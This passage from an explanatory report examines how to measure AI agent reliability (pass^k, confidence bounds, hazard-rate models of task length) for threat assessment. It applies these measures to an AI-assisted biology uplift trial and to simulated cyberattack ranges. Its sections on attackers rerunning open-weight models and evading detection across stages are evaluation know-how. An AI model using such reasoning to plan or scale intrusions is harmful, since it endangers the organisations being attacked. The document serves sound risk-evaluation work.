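| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 38 (7.5%) |

The published figure for Claude Opus 5 is the unbiased estimate, regardless of how the paper describes its method. Opus 5 passed another 160 tasks between 1 and 19 times, which would almost certainly have raised a plug-in estimate above the published figure. The other models' published figures are higher than their unbiased estimates, as expected from the plug-in method. With the unbiased estimate for every model, Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 34 points on pass^20, not 30, and Qwen3.8-27B solved 7.5% of the tasks every time, not 10.9%.

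### What a perfect record shows

If a model passes all of its trials, both estimators give 100% for every k, and the usual formula for the standard error gives zero. That doesn't mean the model never fails. A model with success rate p has a p^n chance of passing n trials in a row, so a long run of successes rules out low values of p but not values slightly below 100%. Setting p^n equal to 5% and solving for p gives a lower bound with 95% confidence:

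p ≥ 0.05^(1/n).

| Successes in a row | p is at least | pass^20 is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 0.25% |
| 20 | 86% | 5% |
| 59 | 95% | 36% |
| 299 | 99% | 82% |

A model that passes a task 20 times out of 20 might still manage another 20 in a row only one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that pass^k is at least 50%, an evaluator needs about 4.3 × k successes in a row, or 87 for k = 20. Showing that it is at least 90% takes about 28 × k, or 569 for k = 20. If a threat required 1,000 successes in a row, the evaluator would need 4,322 just to show that pass^k is at least 50%, so for threats like that the evaluator has to rely on a model of how failures occur.

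The range is even wider with a mixed record. After 8 successes in 10 trials, a 90% confidence interval for p runs from 49% to 96%, which puts pass^8 anywhere from 0.3% to 74%. Given that range, the choice between estimates of 2.2% and 16.8% seems unimportant.

Ruling out reliable success takes far fewer trials than demonstrating it. After ten failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on the per-trial success rate p is 26%. At that bound, the chance of at least one success in the next ten trials is 95%, so the ten failures are little evidence against a threat that needs only one success. But the chance of five successes in a row is at most 0.12%. An assessor can therefore dismiss a threat that needs five in a row after ten trials, provided that the elicitation was as good as an attacker's would be and the task fairly represented the real one.

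### Why differences between tasks matter

These bounds apply to one task. A benchmark averages over many tasks, and the average of p^k across them is always at least as large as the k-th power of the average p. For example, if two tasks have success rates of 90% and 40%, pass^5 is 59% on the first and 1% on the second, for an average of 30%. Raising their average success rate of 65% to the fifth power gives only 11.6%.

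The general proof is short. Let m be the average of p over all tasks. For k of 2 or more, the graph of p^k curves upwards, so it never falls below the straight line that touches it at m:

p^k ≥ m^k + k m^(k − 1) (p − m).

Averaging both sides over the tasks makes the last term vanish, because the differences p − m add up to zero. The average of p^k is therefore at least m^k. The two are equal only if every task has the same success rate.

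In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) use the size of this gap as a diagnostic. They prove the inequality for trials that share a hidden condition, such as the task's difficulty, a common prompt template or the state of a cache. If measured pass^k is far above the k-th power of the average success rate, the trials are not behaving like independent draws with a single success rate, and the formula p^k should not be applied to the average. Tran-Truong and Le checked the result only on simulated data.

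Thinkingbox reports 20 trials of Claude Opus 5 on each of 507 tasks, with an average success rate of 66.5%. If the model had that success rate on every task, it would pass all 20 trials on about 0.03% of them, which most likely means none of the 507. It actually passed all 20 on 241 tasks, failed all 20 on 106, and succeeded about 60% of the time on the remaining 160. The average therefore describes the model's behaviour on only a minority of the tasks.

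The diagnostic has two weaknesses. First, the plug-in estimator can create a gap where none exists. With ten trials each on identical tasks at p = 80%, it would give a pass^8 of about 29%, when the true value is 17%. Second, an evaluator can't tell from a real gap alone what caused it. If all the trials of one task run in the same hour, a slow server during that hour will make the task look hard. Spreading each task's trials over several days makes it possible to tell a slow server from a hard task.

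For risk assessment, a large gap is a reason to look at results task by task. The 47.5% is the chance of 20 successes in a row on a task picked at random from the benchmark, but attackers don't pick at random. An attacker who can choose among many targets will look for ones the model can handle every time, so a benchmark average understates the attacker's chance of success. An attacker with a particular target faces the model's success rate on that task, which could be 100% or zero.

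### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026), argues that AI agents are becoming more capable much faster than they are becoming more reliable. The paper borrows its definition of reliability from fields such as safety engineering. The definition covers consistency (whether an agent behaves the same way each time), robustness (whether it copes when conditions change), predictability (whether it can tell when it is likely to fail), and safety (how severe the consequences are when it does fail).

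The team tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the airline tasks from tau-bench and on GAIA, a set of open-ended questions for AI assistants. Its results page, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, reports that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on highly structured tasks and hardly at all on open-ended ones. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Most handled technical faults well, but some did worse when the instructions were reworded, which is another reason to include variants in a test. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the team suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem.

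Consistency in this sense differs from pass^k because an agent that fails every time is also consistent. On Thinkingbox, for example, MiniMax-M2.5 failed all 20 trials on 504 of the 507 tasks. Someone assessing a threat cares about consistent success, so a finding that small models are consistent is not in itself a reason to worry about them.

Some of the lag in pass^k is also arithmetic. Pass^k stays low while single-attempt accuracy climbs, then rises quickly as accuracy nears 100%. If a model's success rate on every task rises from 50% to 90%, its pass^8 goes from 0.4% to 43%, still less than half its single-attempt score. If the rate then rises to 99%, pass^8 reaches 92%.

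Later models seem to be getting more consistent. Of the Thinkingbox tasks that each model solved at least once in 20 trials, GPT-5.2 solved 10% every time, GPT-5.4 28%, GPT-5.6 Sol 19% and GPT-6 Astra 64%. Their single-attempt scores were 46%, 65%, 62% and 58%, respectively, so consistency more than doubled between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra while accuracy fell. For the open-weight Kimi models, the share solved every time rose from 4% with K2.6 to 14% with K3.

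Humanity's First Exam also shows newer models answering more consistently. The gap between the share of questions passed at least once in four attempts and the share passed all four times fell from 3.1 points for GPT-6 Astra to 0.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 9.2 points for Claude Fable 5.1 to 3.8 for Claude Fable 5.2. These are short questions, though, and the Princeton team found the least progress on long, open-ended work.

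Developers can also train for consistency. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on business tasks similar to those in the benchmark, which raised its single-attempt score from 51.7% to 60.8%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* reports that the share of tasks the model could solve at least once in 20 trials hardly changed, so the training mostly made it more dependable at tasks it could already do.

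The lag that the Princeton team measured was therefore probably specific to the models of that period, and an assessor shouldn't assume that a new model with a high best-of-k score will be erratic. A more reliable model can also solve fewer tasks overall. In 20 trials of each Thinkingbox task, GPT-6 Astra solved 71% of the tasks at least once and 46% every time, while GPT-5.4 solved 91% at least once and 25% every time. If those tasks stood for one stage of an attack, GPT-5.4 would be the more dangerous model when the attacker needs only one success, and GPT-6 Astra would be more dangerous when the attacker needs 20 in a row.

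## Estimating success over many stages and long tasks

An attack with ten stages requires success at ten different tasks, while pass^10 is the chance of succeeding at the same task ten times. A model that always succeeds at half the tasks in a benchmark and never at the other half has an average pass^10 of 50%. But if an attack consisted of ten tasks drawn at random from that benchmark, the model could complete it only if all ten came from the half it can do, which has a probability of 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.

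The chance of passing k different tasks drawn at random, with one attempt at each, is the average single-attempt success rate raised to the power k. Claude Opus 5 passed 47.5% of Li and colleagues' business tasks in all 20 attempts. But its average single-attempt success rate was 66.5%, so it would have only about a 0.03% chance of passing 20 different tasks in one attempt each.

### Multiplying the stages

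The stages of a real attack are not a random sample from a benchmark. For a particular sequence of s stages, the chance of completing them all is

P(all) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(stage s, given all earlier stages).

This is always true but hard to use, because the evaluator would have to test each stage from the position that success at the earlier ones leaves the attacker in. Assessors more often have a separate success rate for each stage and multiply those:

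P(all) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_s.

The shorter formula, the product rule, works under four conditions:

- Every stage is necessary. If the attacker can go round a stage, the product is too low.
- Each rate covers all the attempts the attacker gets at that stage, including any risk of a terminal failure.
- Each rate comes from a realistic starting point. A model that does well with a tidy description of a network may do worse with its own incomplete notes from the stage before.
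- The stages succeed or fail independently. A badly defended target makes every stage easier at once, which raises the chance of completing them all.

Without assuming independence, the separate success rates give only a range for the chance of completing every stage. That chance can't be higher than the lowest rate, or lower than one minus the sum of the failure rates. Ten stages at 95% each have between a 50% and a 95% chance of all succeeding, and the product rule gives 60%. With ten stages at 50%, the range is from zero to 50%, and the product rule gives 0.1%. A very small product therefore depends heavily on the assumption of independence, and an assessor who uses one to dismiss a threat needs some evidence that the stages are independent.

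Averaging across stages also gives the wrong answer. For two stages with success rates of 90% and 40%, the chance of completing both is the product, 36%. Squaring the average rate gives 42%, and averaging the two pass^2 scores gives 48.5%. Both are too high because a strong stage can't make up for a weak one. Improving the weaker stage also helps more. Adding ten points to the 40% stage would raise the product to 45%, while adding them to the 90% stage would raise it only to 40%.

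### A trial that measured single tasks and the whole sequence

Few studies report how often the same people succeed at single stages and at the full sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one that did. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks without a teacher. A random half could use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus), which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

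| | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| Product of the three rates | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Actually completed all three | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the trial's five tasks, including two of the three core tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. If the advantages on individual tasks had multiplied, the group with AI would have completed the sequence about 1.6 times as often as the group without it. The observed ratio was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval is 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't show whether the advantages multiply.

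The product rule gave too low an answer for both groups, and two of its conditions clearly failed. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so the virus production rate already includes the people who failed at cell culture. Multiplying by the cell culture rate counts those failures twice. People who succeeded at one task were also more likely to succeed at another, so the tasks were not independent. In the internet-only group, five of the nine people who produced the virus (56%) had also completed the cloning task, compared with 18% of the whole group. In the AI group, four of 14 (29%) had, compared with 16%. These numbers are small, but one would expect such a link because people vary in ability and persistence.

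All of these rates include retries, so they are higher than single-attempt rates would have been. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked within the eight weeks, and those who succeeded at cell culture typically needed three attempts with AI and four without.

The trial also made the sequence easier than a real one. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and gave everyone the DNA needed for virus production, so participants whose cloning had failed could still continue. In a real project, that failure would have blocked the next stage.

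Experts had forecast that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the sequence. These forecasts were much too high, mainly because cloning and virus production were harder than expected. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, says several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat as a result. The author also warns that the trial may understate how much AI could help more practised users, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. The models are also well over a year old, so the trial is better evidence about how stages combine than about what novices could do with AI today.

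### Time horizons

Many tasks don't divide neatly into stages. METR gets round this by using the length of a task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the current version of the test, which has 228 tasks, mostly related to software engineering. METR runs each model on the tasks several times, scores the runs automatically, and fits a curve to the results:

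S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

In a later note for METR, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors explains that a four-hour time horizon means a model can replace four hours of human work, not that it works alone for four hours. The model usually finishes much faster. Horizons also vary by kind of work. According to the note, they are about the same for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. An attack that includes such a stage needs a separate estimate for it.

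### Ord's constant-hazard model

The philosopher Toby Ord asked why a model that can do an eight-hour task can't do a 16-hour one, which might seem to be two eight-hour tasks in a row. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests that the model has the same chance of making a mistake that ruins the task in each minute the task would take a human. The chance of failing in the next short stretch, given no failure so far, is called the hazard rate.

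The formula follows from the product rule. Divide a task of length t into n equal pieces, each with a failure chance of λt/n, where λ is the hazard rate. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λt) as the pieces get smaller. This is the formula for radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. Writing T₅₀ for that horizon,

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

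To find the horizon for any other success rate q, set S(t) equal to q and solve for t:

T_q = T₅₀ × ln(q) / ln(0.5).

For q = 80%, this gives 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and for q = 99%, about one seventieth. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about seven minutes or less.

The same formula predicts how long the 99% horizon will lag behind the 50% horizon. If all horizons double at the same rate, the 99% horizon reaches a given length log₂(69), or about 6.1, doublings later. Ord used the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in early 2025. METR later reported that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months. The last column of the table uses a doubling time of four months.

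| Success rate | Share of 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Delay at 7 months | Delay at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1.6 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 2.7 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 | 43 months | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 | 66 months | 38 months |

At the faster rate, models go from succeeding at a task half the time to succeeding 99% of the time in two years, instead of more than three and a half. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about 13 months instead of 23. Someone who dismissed a threat in 2025 because it needed 99% reliability would have had much less time than the original figures implied.

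These delays are accurate only if horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace. METR found that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. This match is weaker evidence for equal growth because, as METR notes, the two estimates are not fully independent. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so a model's results on very hard tasks can shift its 80% horizon.

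Ord's evidence for the constant hazard rate was that it fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.25, while a constant hazard rate predicts 0.32. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes later METR figures for the same system of about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. Human results fitted less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate predicts a 6% chance of success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

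### Does the hazard rate fall during a task?

In February 2026 Ord changed position. The physician and researcher Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/b)^a),

where b sets the scale and a, the shape, describes how the hazard rate changes. If a is 1, the rate is constant. It falls as the task goes on if a is below 1, and rises if a is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, puts the typical value at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and concludes that agents probably don't have a half-life after all.

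With a shape of 0.6, an AI does better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. At four times its 50% horizon, it would succeed 20% of the time, compared with 6% under a constant failure rate. The 99% horizon shrinks from about one seventieth of the 50% horizon to less than one thousandth. With a four-month doubling time, the delay before 99% reliability grows from 24 months to 41.

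But a falling hazard rate across a whole set of tasks doesn't show that the rate falls within any of them. For example, a set might contain two equally common kinds of task, one on which a model has a half-life of 10 minutes and one on which it has a half-life of 100 minutes, with a constant hazard rate in every task. The average success rate would be 72% for 10-minute tasks and 29% for 80-minute tasks, whereas a single constant hazard rate that gave 72% at 10 minutes would give only 7% at 80. Nearly all the successes on long tasks would come from the easier kind, so the average would fall more slowly than it would under that single rate. Ord had pointed out this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

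Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the problem is general. If β in METR's curve is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can reproduce the curve exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazard rates. Within Zhao's family of models, the curve shows only that the shape a is at least as large as β. If β is 0.8, for example, the hazard rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising, and no amount of data on single runs would show which.

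### What repeated runs add

Running the same task more than once gives some of the missing information, because its difficulty stays the same from run to run. In Zhao's model, each task has an unknown difficulty Z, and the chance of success on one run is exp(−Z(t/b)^a). The chance of success on all of r independent runs is exp(−rZ(t/b)^a). Multiplying the difficulty by r has the same effect as multiplying the length by r^(1/a), so after averaging over tasks,

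pass^r at length t = pass^1 at length r^(1/a) × t.

With a constant hazard rate, succeeding four times at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a four-hour task, so requiring four successes cuts the 50% horizon to a quarter. The cut is larger if the hazard rate falls during a task and smaller if it rises.

Alfredo Merlet Echavarría made this comparison on METR's data in October 2026. Zhao reports that the 50% horizon for four successes out of four was on average 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary horizon in the older version of METR's test and 2.39 times shorter in the newer one. A model with an ordinary horizon of eight hours would have a four-run horizon of about three hours and 25 minutes. In Zhao's formula, these ratios correspond to a shape of about 1.6, which means the hazard rate rises. Hamilton, however, had found values below 1 when fitting single-run success rates.

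The reduction is fairly small because a model's runs at one task tend to end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian found that all the runs agreed in 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% that they would expect if runs were independent. The four-run horizon does not measure success across four different tasks. A model needs an 84% success rate on each of four randomly drawn tasks to have an even chance of completing them all, and on METR's curve with β = 1 that shortens the horizon by a factor of 5.3.

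Zhao's own analysis of METR's data found no evidence that hazard rates fall within tasks. For the strongest models, it often pointed to rising rates. The main analysis did so for all five of the strongest models in the older version of the test and for nine out of ten in the newer version. But when Zhao kept only the tasks in the newer version with measured rather than estimated human times, the analysis pointed to rising rates for none of the ten. It also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length.

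### When a longer task makes the same steps harder

Using a hazard rate within a task also assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao proves that if scores recorded only at the end of tasks are compatible with this assumption, they can't reveal whether it is false. Testing it requires recording whether the model was still right at some fixed point during the task.

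Zhao built an arithmetic task for this purpose. The model starts with a number, multiplies it by the first entry in one list, adds the first entry in another, and continues through the lists in the same way, reporting each result. A 24-step problem is the first half of a 48-step problem, so the first 24 answers should be equally easy in both. Each of four experiments used 100 new problems, with eight runs of every problem at each length.

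| Experiment | Model | Steps in the two versions | Drop in runs with all shared steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (12.8 with recommended settings) |
| Search for causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the problem ended there, and 573 of 800 did when it continued to step 48. In the replication with recommended settings, most of the extra mistakes in the longer problem came shortly before step 24. The failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the problem ended there and 13.4% when 24 more steps followed.

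The longer lists in the prompt were the largest cause of the drop. For Qwen3-8B, their effect was larger than the whole drop in the third experiment because other changes to the wording partly offset it. This is surprising, since the longer lists added only 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the drop, and much of the rest appeared when Zhao kept the long lists but changed how many answers the model had to give.

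Mistakes also built up faster in the second half of the long problems. If the hazard rate were constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. For Qwen3-8B, the measured chance was 50 to 63 percentage points lower than this prediction, averaged over the problems. For gpt-oss-20b, on 96 steps, it was 13 points lower.

The experiments used small open-weight models doing arithmetic, so the effect sizes probably don't carry over to large models doing real work. But they show that evaluators can't assume a stage is as easy in the middle of a long job as it is in a separate test. Multiplying success rates from short, separate tests may overstate the chance that a model completes all the stages in one continuous run.

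An attacker may be able to avoid the higher error rate on long tasks by splitting up the work. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. Splitting the work this way only helps if someone can supply a correct intermediate result.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's own mistakes can also make later steps harder. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers, then a series of words, and asked for a running total of the matching numbers. The task required no planning or other knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per step, that would have taken 69 turns.

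To find out why, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though the researchers scored each update separately and didn't penalise a model for starting from a wrong total. Larger models did better with a long record, but not with one full of mistakes. This is probably because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so errors in the text make further errors more likely.

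Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Leading models now reason this way, so this effect is probably a smaller concern than it was. But Zhao's Qwen3-8B also reasoned and still did worse on longer problems.

Reasoning also made very long sequences possible. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 steps in a single response and Claude Sonnet 4 could carry out 432. If the steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, those lengths imply accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95% per step. That difference of 0.04 percentage points let GPT-5 carry out five times as many steps, but a test of single steps would almost certainly miss it.

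### Why METR does not estimate 99% horizons

METR publishes time horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%, but many threats require a much higher rate at each stage. An attack with 20 equally hard stages and no retries needs a 96.6% success rate at each stage to have a 50% chance of succeeding. Extending the fitted curve to higher success rates can be unreliable, because curves that are similar in the middle can differ greatly at the ends. The table gives the horizons under three such curves for a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours.

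| Success rate | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, a = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 h 35 min | 1 h 13 min | 2 h |
| 90% | 1 h 13 min | 21 min | 53 min |
| 99% | 7 min | 25 seconds | 5 min |

The estimates for 80% differ by a factor of about two at most, but for 99% the longest is 17 times the shortest. Ord reports that in Hamilton's fits, the Weibull curve and METR's type of curve matched the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve gave 99% horizons one twentieth as long. Ord calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

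METR goes further in its note, saying nobody can fit horizons for success rates of 99% or more without much larger and better sets of tasks. It estimates this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. That is close to the 299 successes in a row needed to show with 95% confidence that a success rate is at least 99%, and more than the 228 tasks METR has across all lengths. The tasks have to be varied because a model that is nearly always right may fail only on an unusual kind of problem, which a narrow set could easily leave out.

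Measuring a 99% horizon would require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks have faults such as a wrong reference answer. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. Running the existing tasks more often would not help with either problem.

Even the 50% horizon is imprecise. METR estimated it at four hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the model's chance of completing a four-hour task would be 22% at the bottom of that interval and 87% at the top. Its chance of completing five such tasks in a row would range from about one in 2,000 to one in two.

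## Applying the measure to multi-stage cyberattacks

For the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card of March 2026, OpenAI reviewed past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm. It found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits usable in a real operation, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. According to OpenAI, consistency lets an attacker increase the damage, avoid detection, or both.

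When an attacker targets many victims, the damage grows with the single-attempt success rate, so that rate is the appropriate measure. Pass^k is more appropriate when the attacker wants to stay hidden, because every action has to go unnoticed.

### How OpenAI tested for the three skills

OpenAI paired each skill with a benchmark and counted successes differently on each. It tested end-to-end attacks on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an AI system tries to attack.

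| Skill | Benchmark | Runs per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering exploits | Professional-level security puzzles | 16 | pass@12 |
| End-to-end attack | 15 cyber range scenarios | 16 | At least one success |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench (34 tasks on real flaws in web applications) | 3 | pass@1 |

None of these scores is pass^k. The first is very lenient, because the standard estimator counts a puzzle solved in only one of 16 runs as 75% solved.

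Pass@1 over three runs is the share of all runs that succeed. Unlike a best-of-k score, it goes down when a model is erratic, but it doesn't show how the successes are spread across the tasks. With three runs per task, an average of 80% could mean that the model solved anywhere from 40% to 80% of the tasks all three times. OpenAI could have published the share of tasks solved all three times from the same runs.

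OpenAI chose pass@1 because of cost and detection. Some defences detect attacks by their large number of attempts, and a model that succeeds 80% of the time needs 1.25 attempts on average, while one that succeeds 5% of the time needs 20. Pass@1 is therefore a reasonable guide to how conspicuous a model would be to a defender who watches for volume, but a poor one if the defender reacts to a single mistake.

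The rule for the cyber range instead tests whether the model can complete the attack at all. A model that succeeds in only 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of passing a scenario. Failing a scenario doesn't prove that the model can't complete it, because 16 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 17%. GPT-5.4 passed 11 of the 15 scenarios, one fewer than the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex, and both failed a scenario that the older GPT-5.2-Codex had passed. The newer models may have been worse at that scenario, but luck could produce the same pattern if all three had a success rate of a few percent.

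OpenAI regarded strong results on all three benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient for high cyber capability. Its range had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack, and less clutter than a network in everyday use. One scenario did temporarily lock out an agent that set off too many defences at once, and all three models that attempted it failed all 16 times.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

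Six months later, OpenAI had dropped this method. The cybersecurity section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no three-skill analysis and no result for the old range. OpenAI retired CVE-Bench and the security puzzles because scores were too close to the maximum to be informative.

Several of the replacements score a model on its best attempts. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. It pools five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full marks. Astra scored 100%, although OpenAI suspects the model had encountered some of the flaws in training. On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing programs without their source code, OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4. Astra's pass@4 was 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

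The new scoring suits part of OpenAI's current definition of "Critical" capability. A model reaches that level if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Attackers can search for exploits in private, so one success is enough, even after many failed attempts. In a supervised test, Astra took 29 hours to build an exploit for a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, then another 12 to adapt it to the official release.

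Best-of-k scores are less informative about the second condition, because an attack on a live network can fail in ways the attacker can't undo. The card does apply an all-of-k rule to the model's own defences. In one jailbreak test that allows n attacks, Astra passes only if it withholds harmful help in all n.

### Complete attacks on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes how many runs in each set completed the whole attack, so readers can work out both pass@k and pass^k. Its best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and starts after the intruder has gained access to the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

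Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It did so in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). A later version completed the range in 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the open-weight model Kimi K3. Kimi K3 completed the range in 1 of 10 runs, compared with 7 of 10 for the best closed model tested by then (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

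| Model | Complete attacks | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 30% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 70.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 70.8% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 96.7% | 16.7% |
| Best closed model by July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 99.2% | 29.2% |

The last two columns are unbiased estimates of pass@3 and pass^3. The later Mythos Preview looks almost certain to succeed if judged by pass@3 alone, but unreliable if judged by pass^3 alone.

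Ten runs are too few to estimate either number precisely. Six successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from 26% to 88%, which puts pass^3 between 2% and 68%. Even the improvement from 3 completions to 6 could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the later one would get at least six about 18% of the time. But the later version also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, and the first version never did, so the improvement was probably real.

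Kimi K3's single success matters more than its pass^3 suggests, because anyone can download the model and run it as often as they like. If its true success rate were 10%, 22 attempts would have a 90% chance of producing at least one complete attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one full-length run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even at $85 a run, 22 attempts would cost less than $1,900.

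That calculation assumes the target does nothing about the first 21 attempts. The Last Ones has no defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off an alert. Suppose each of the 32 steps carried a 2% risk that someone would notice and end the attack. The chance of going unnoticed through all 32 steps would be 52%, so a model that completes 60% of undefended runs would complete about 31% of defended ones. A failed attempt might also make the defenders more alert to the next one.

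### From complete attacks to single steps

If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of completing them all would mean a 96.3% chance of success at each step, since 0.963^32 is about 0.30. A 60% chance would mean 98.4%. When the model went from 3 completions to 6, its failure rate per step would have fallen from 3.7% to 1.6%. Completing 90% of runs would require a per-step failure rate of 0.33%, and completing 99% would require 0.03%.

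These rates describe how often a model gets permanently stuck, which is much rarer than making a mistake. A model on the range can recover from errors and try again until it uses up its 100 million tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit and expects a larger budget to help. An attacker willing to spend more on tokens could therefore have a lower failure rate at each step than calculated here.

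The early steps must be easier than the later ones, because unsuccessful runs got further on average than they would have if every step were equally hard. With a constant failure rate of 3.7% per step, the first Mythos Preview's unsuccessful runs would have ended after about 12 steps on average. They ended after about 18, a figure calculated from its overall average of 22 steps and its three complete runs. For Kimi K3, which averaged 17 steps overall, the same calculation predicts about 10 steps, but its unsuccessful runs ended after about 15.

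Models also seem to stall at particular points. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stopped making progress. AISI notes that the record of a run doesn't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for one step or because it can't sustain a long operation.

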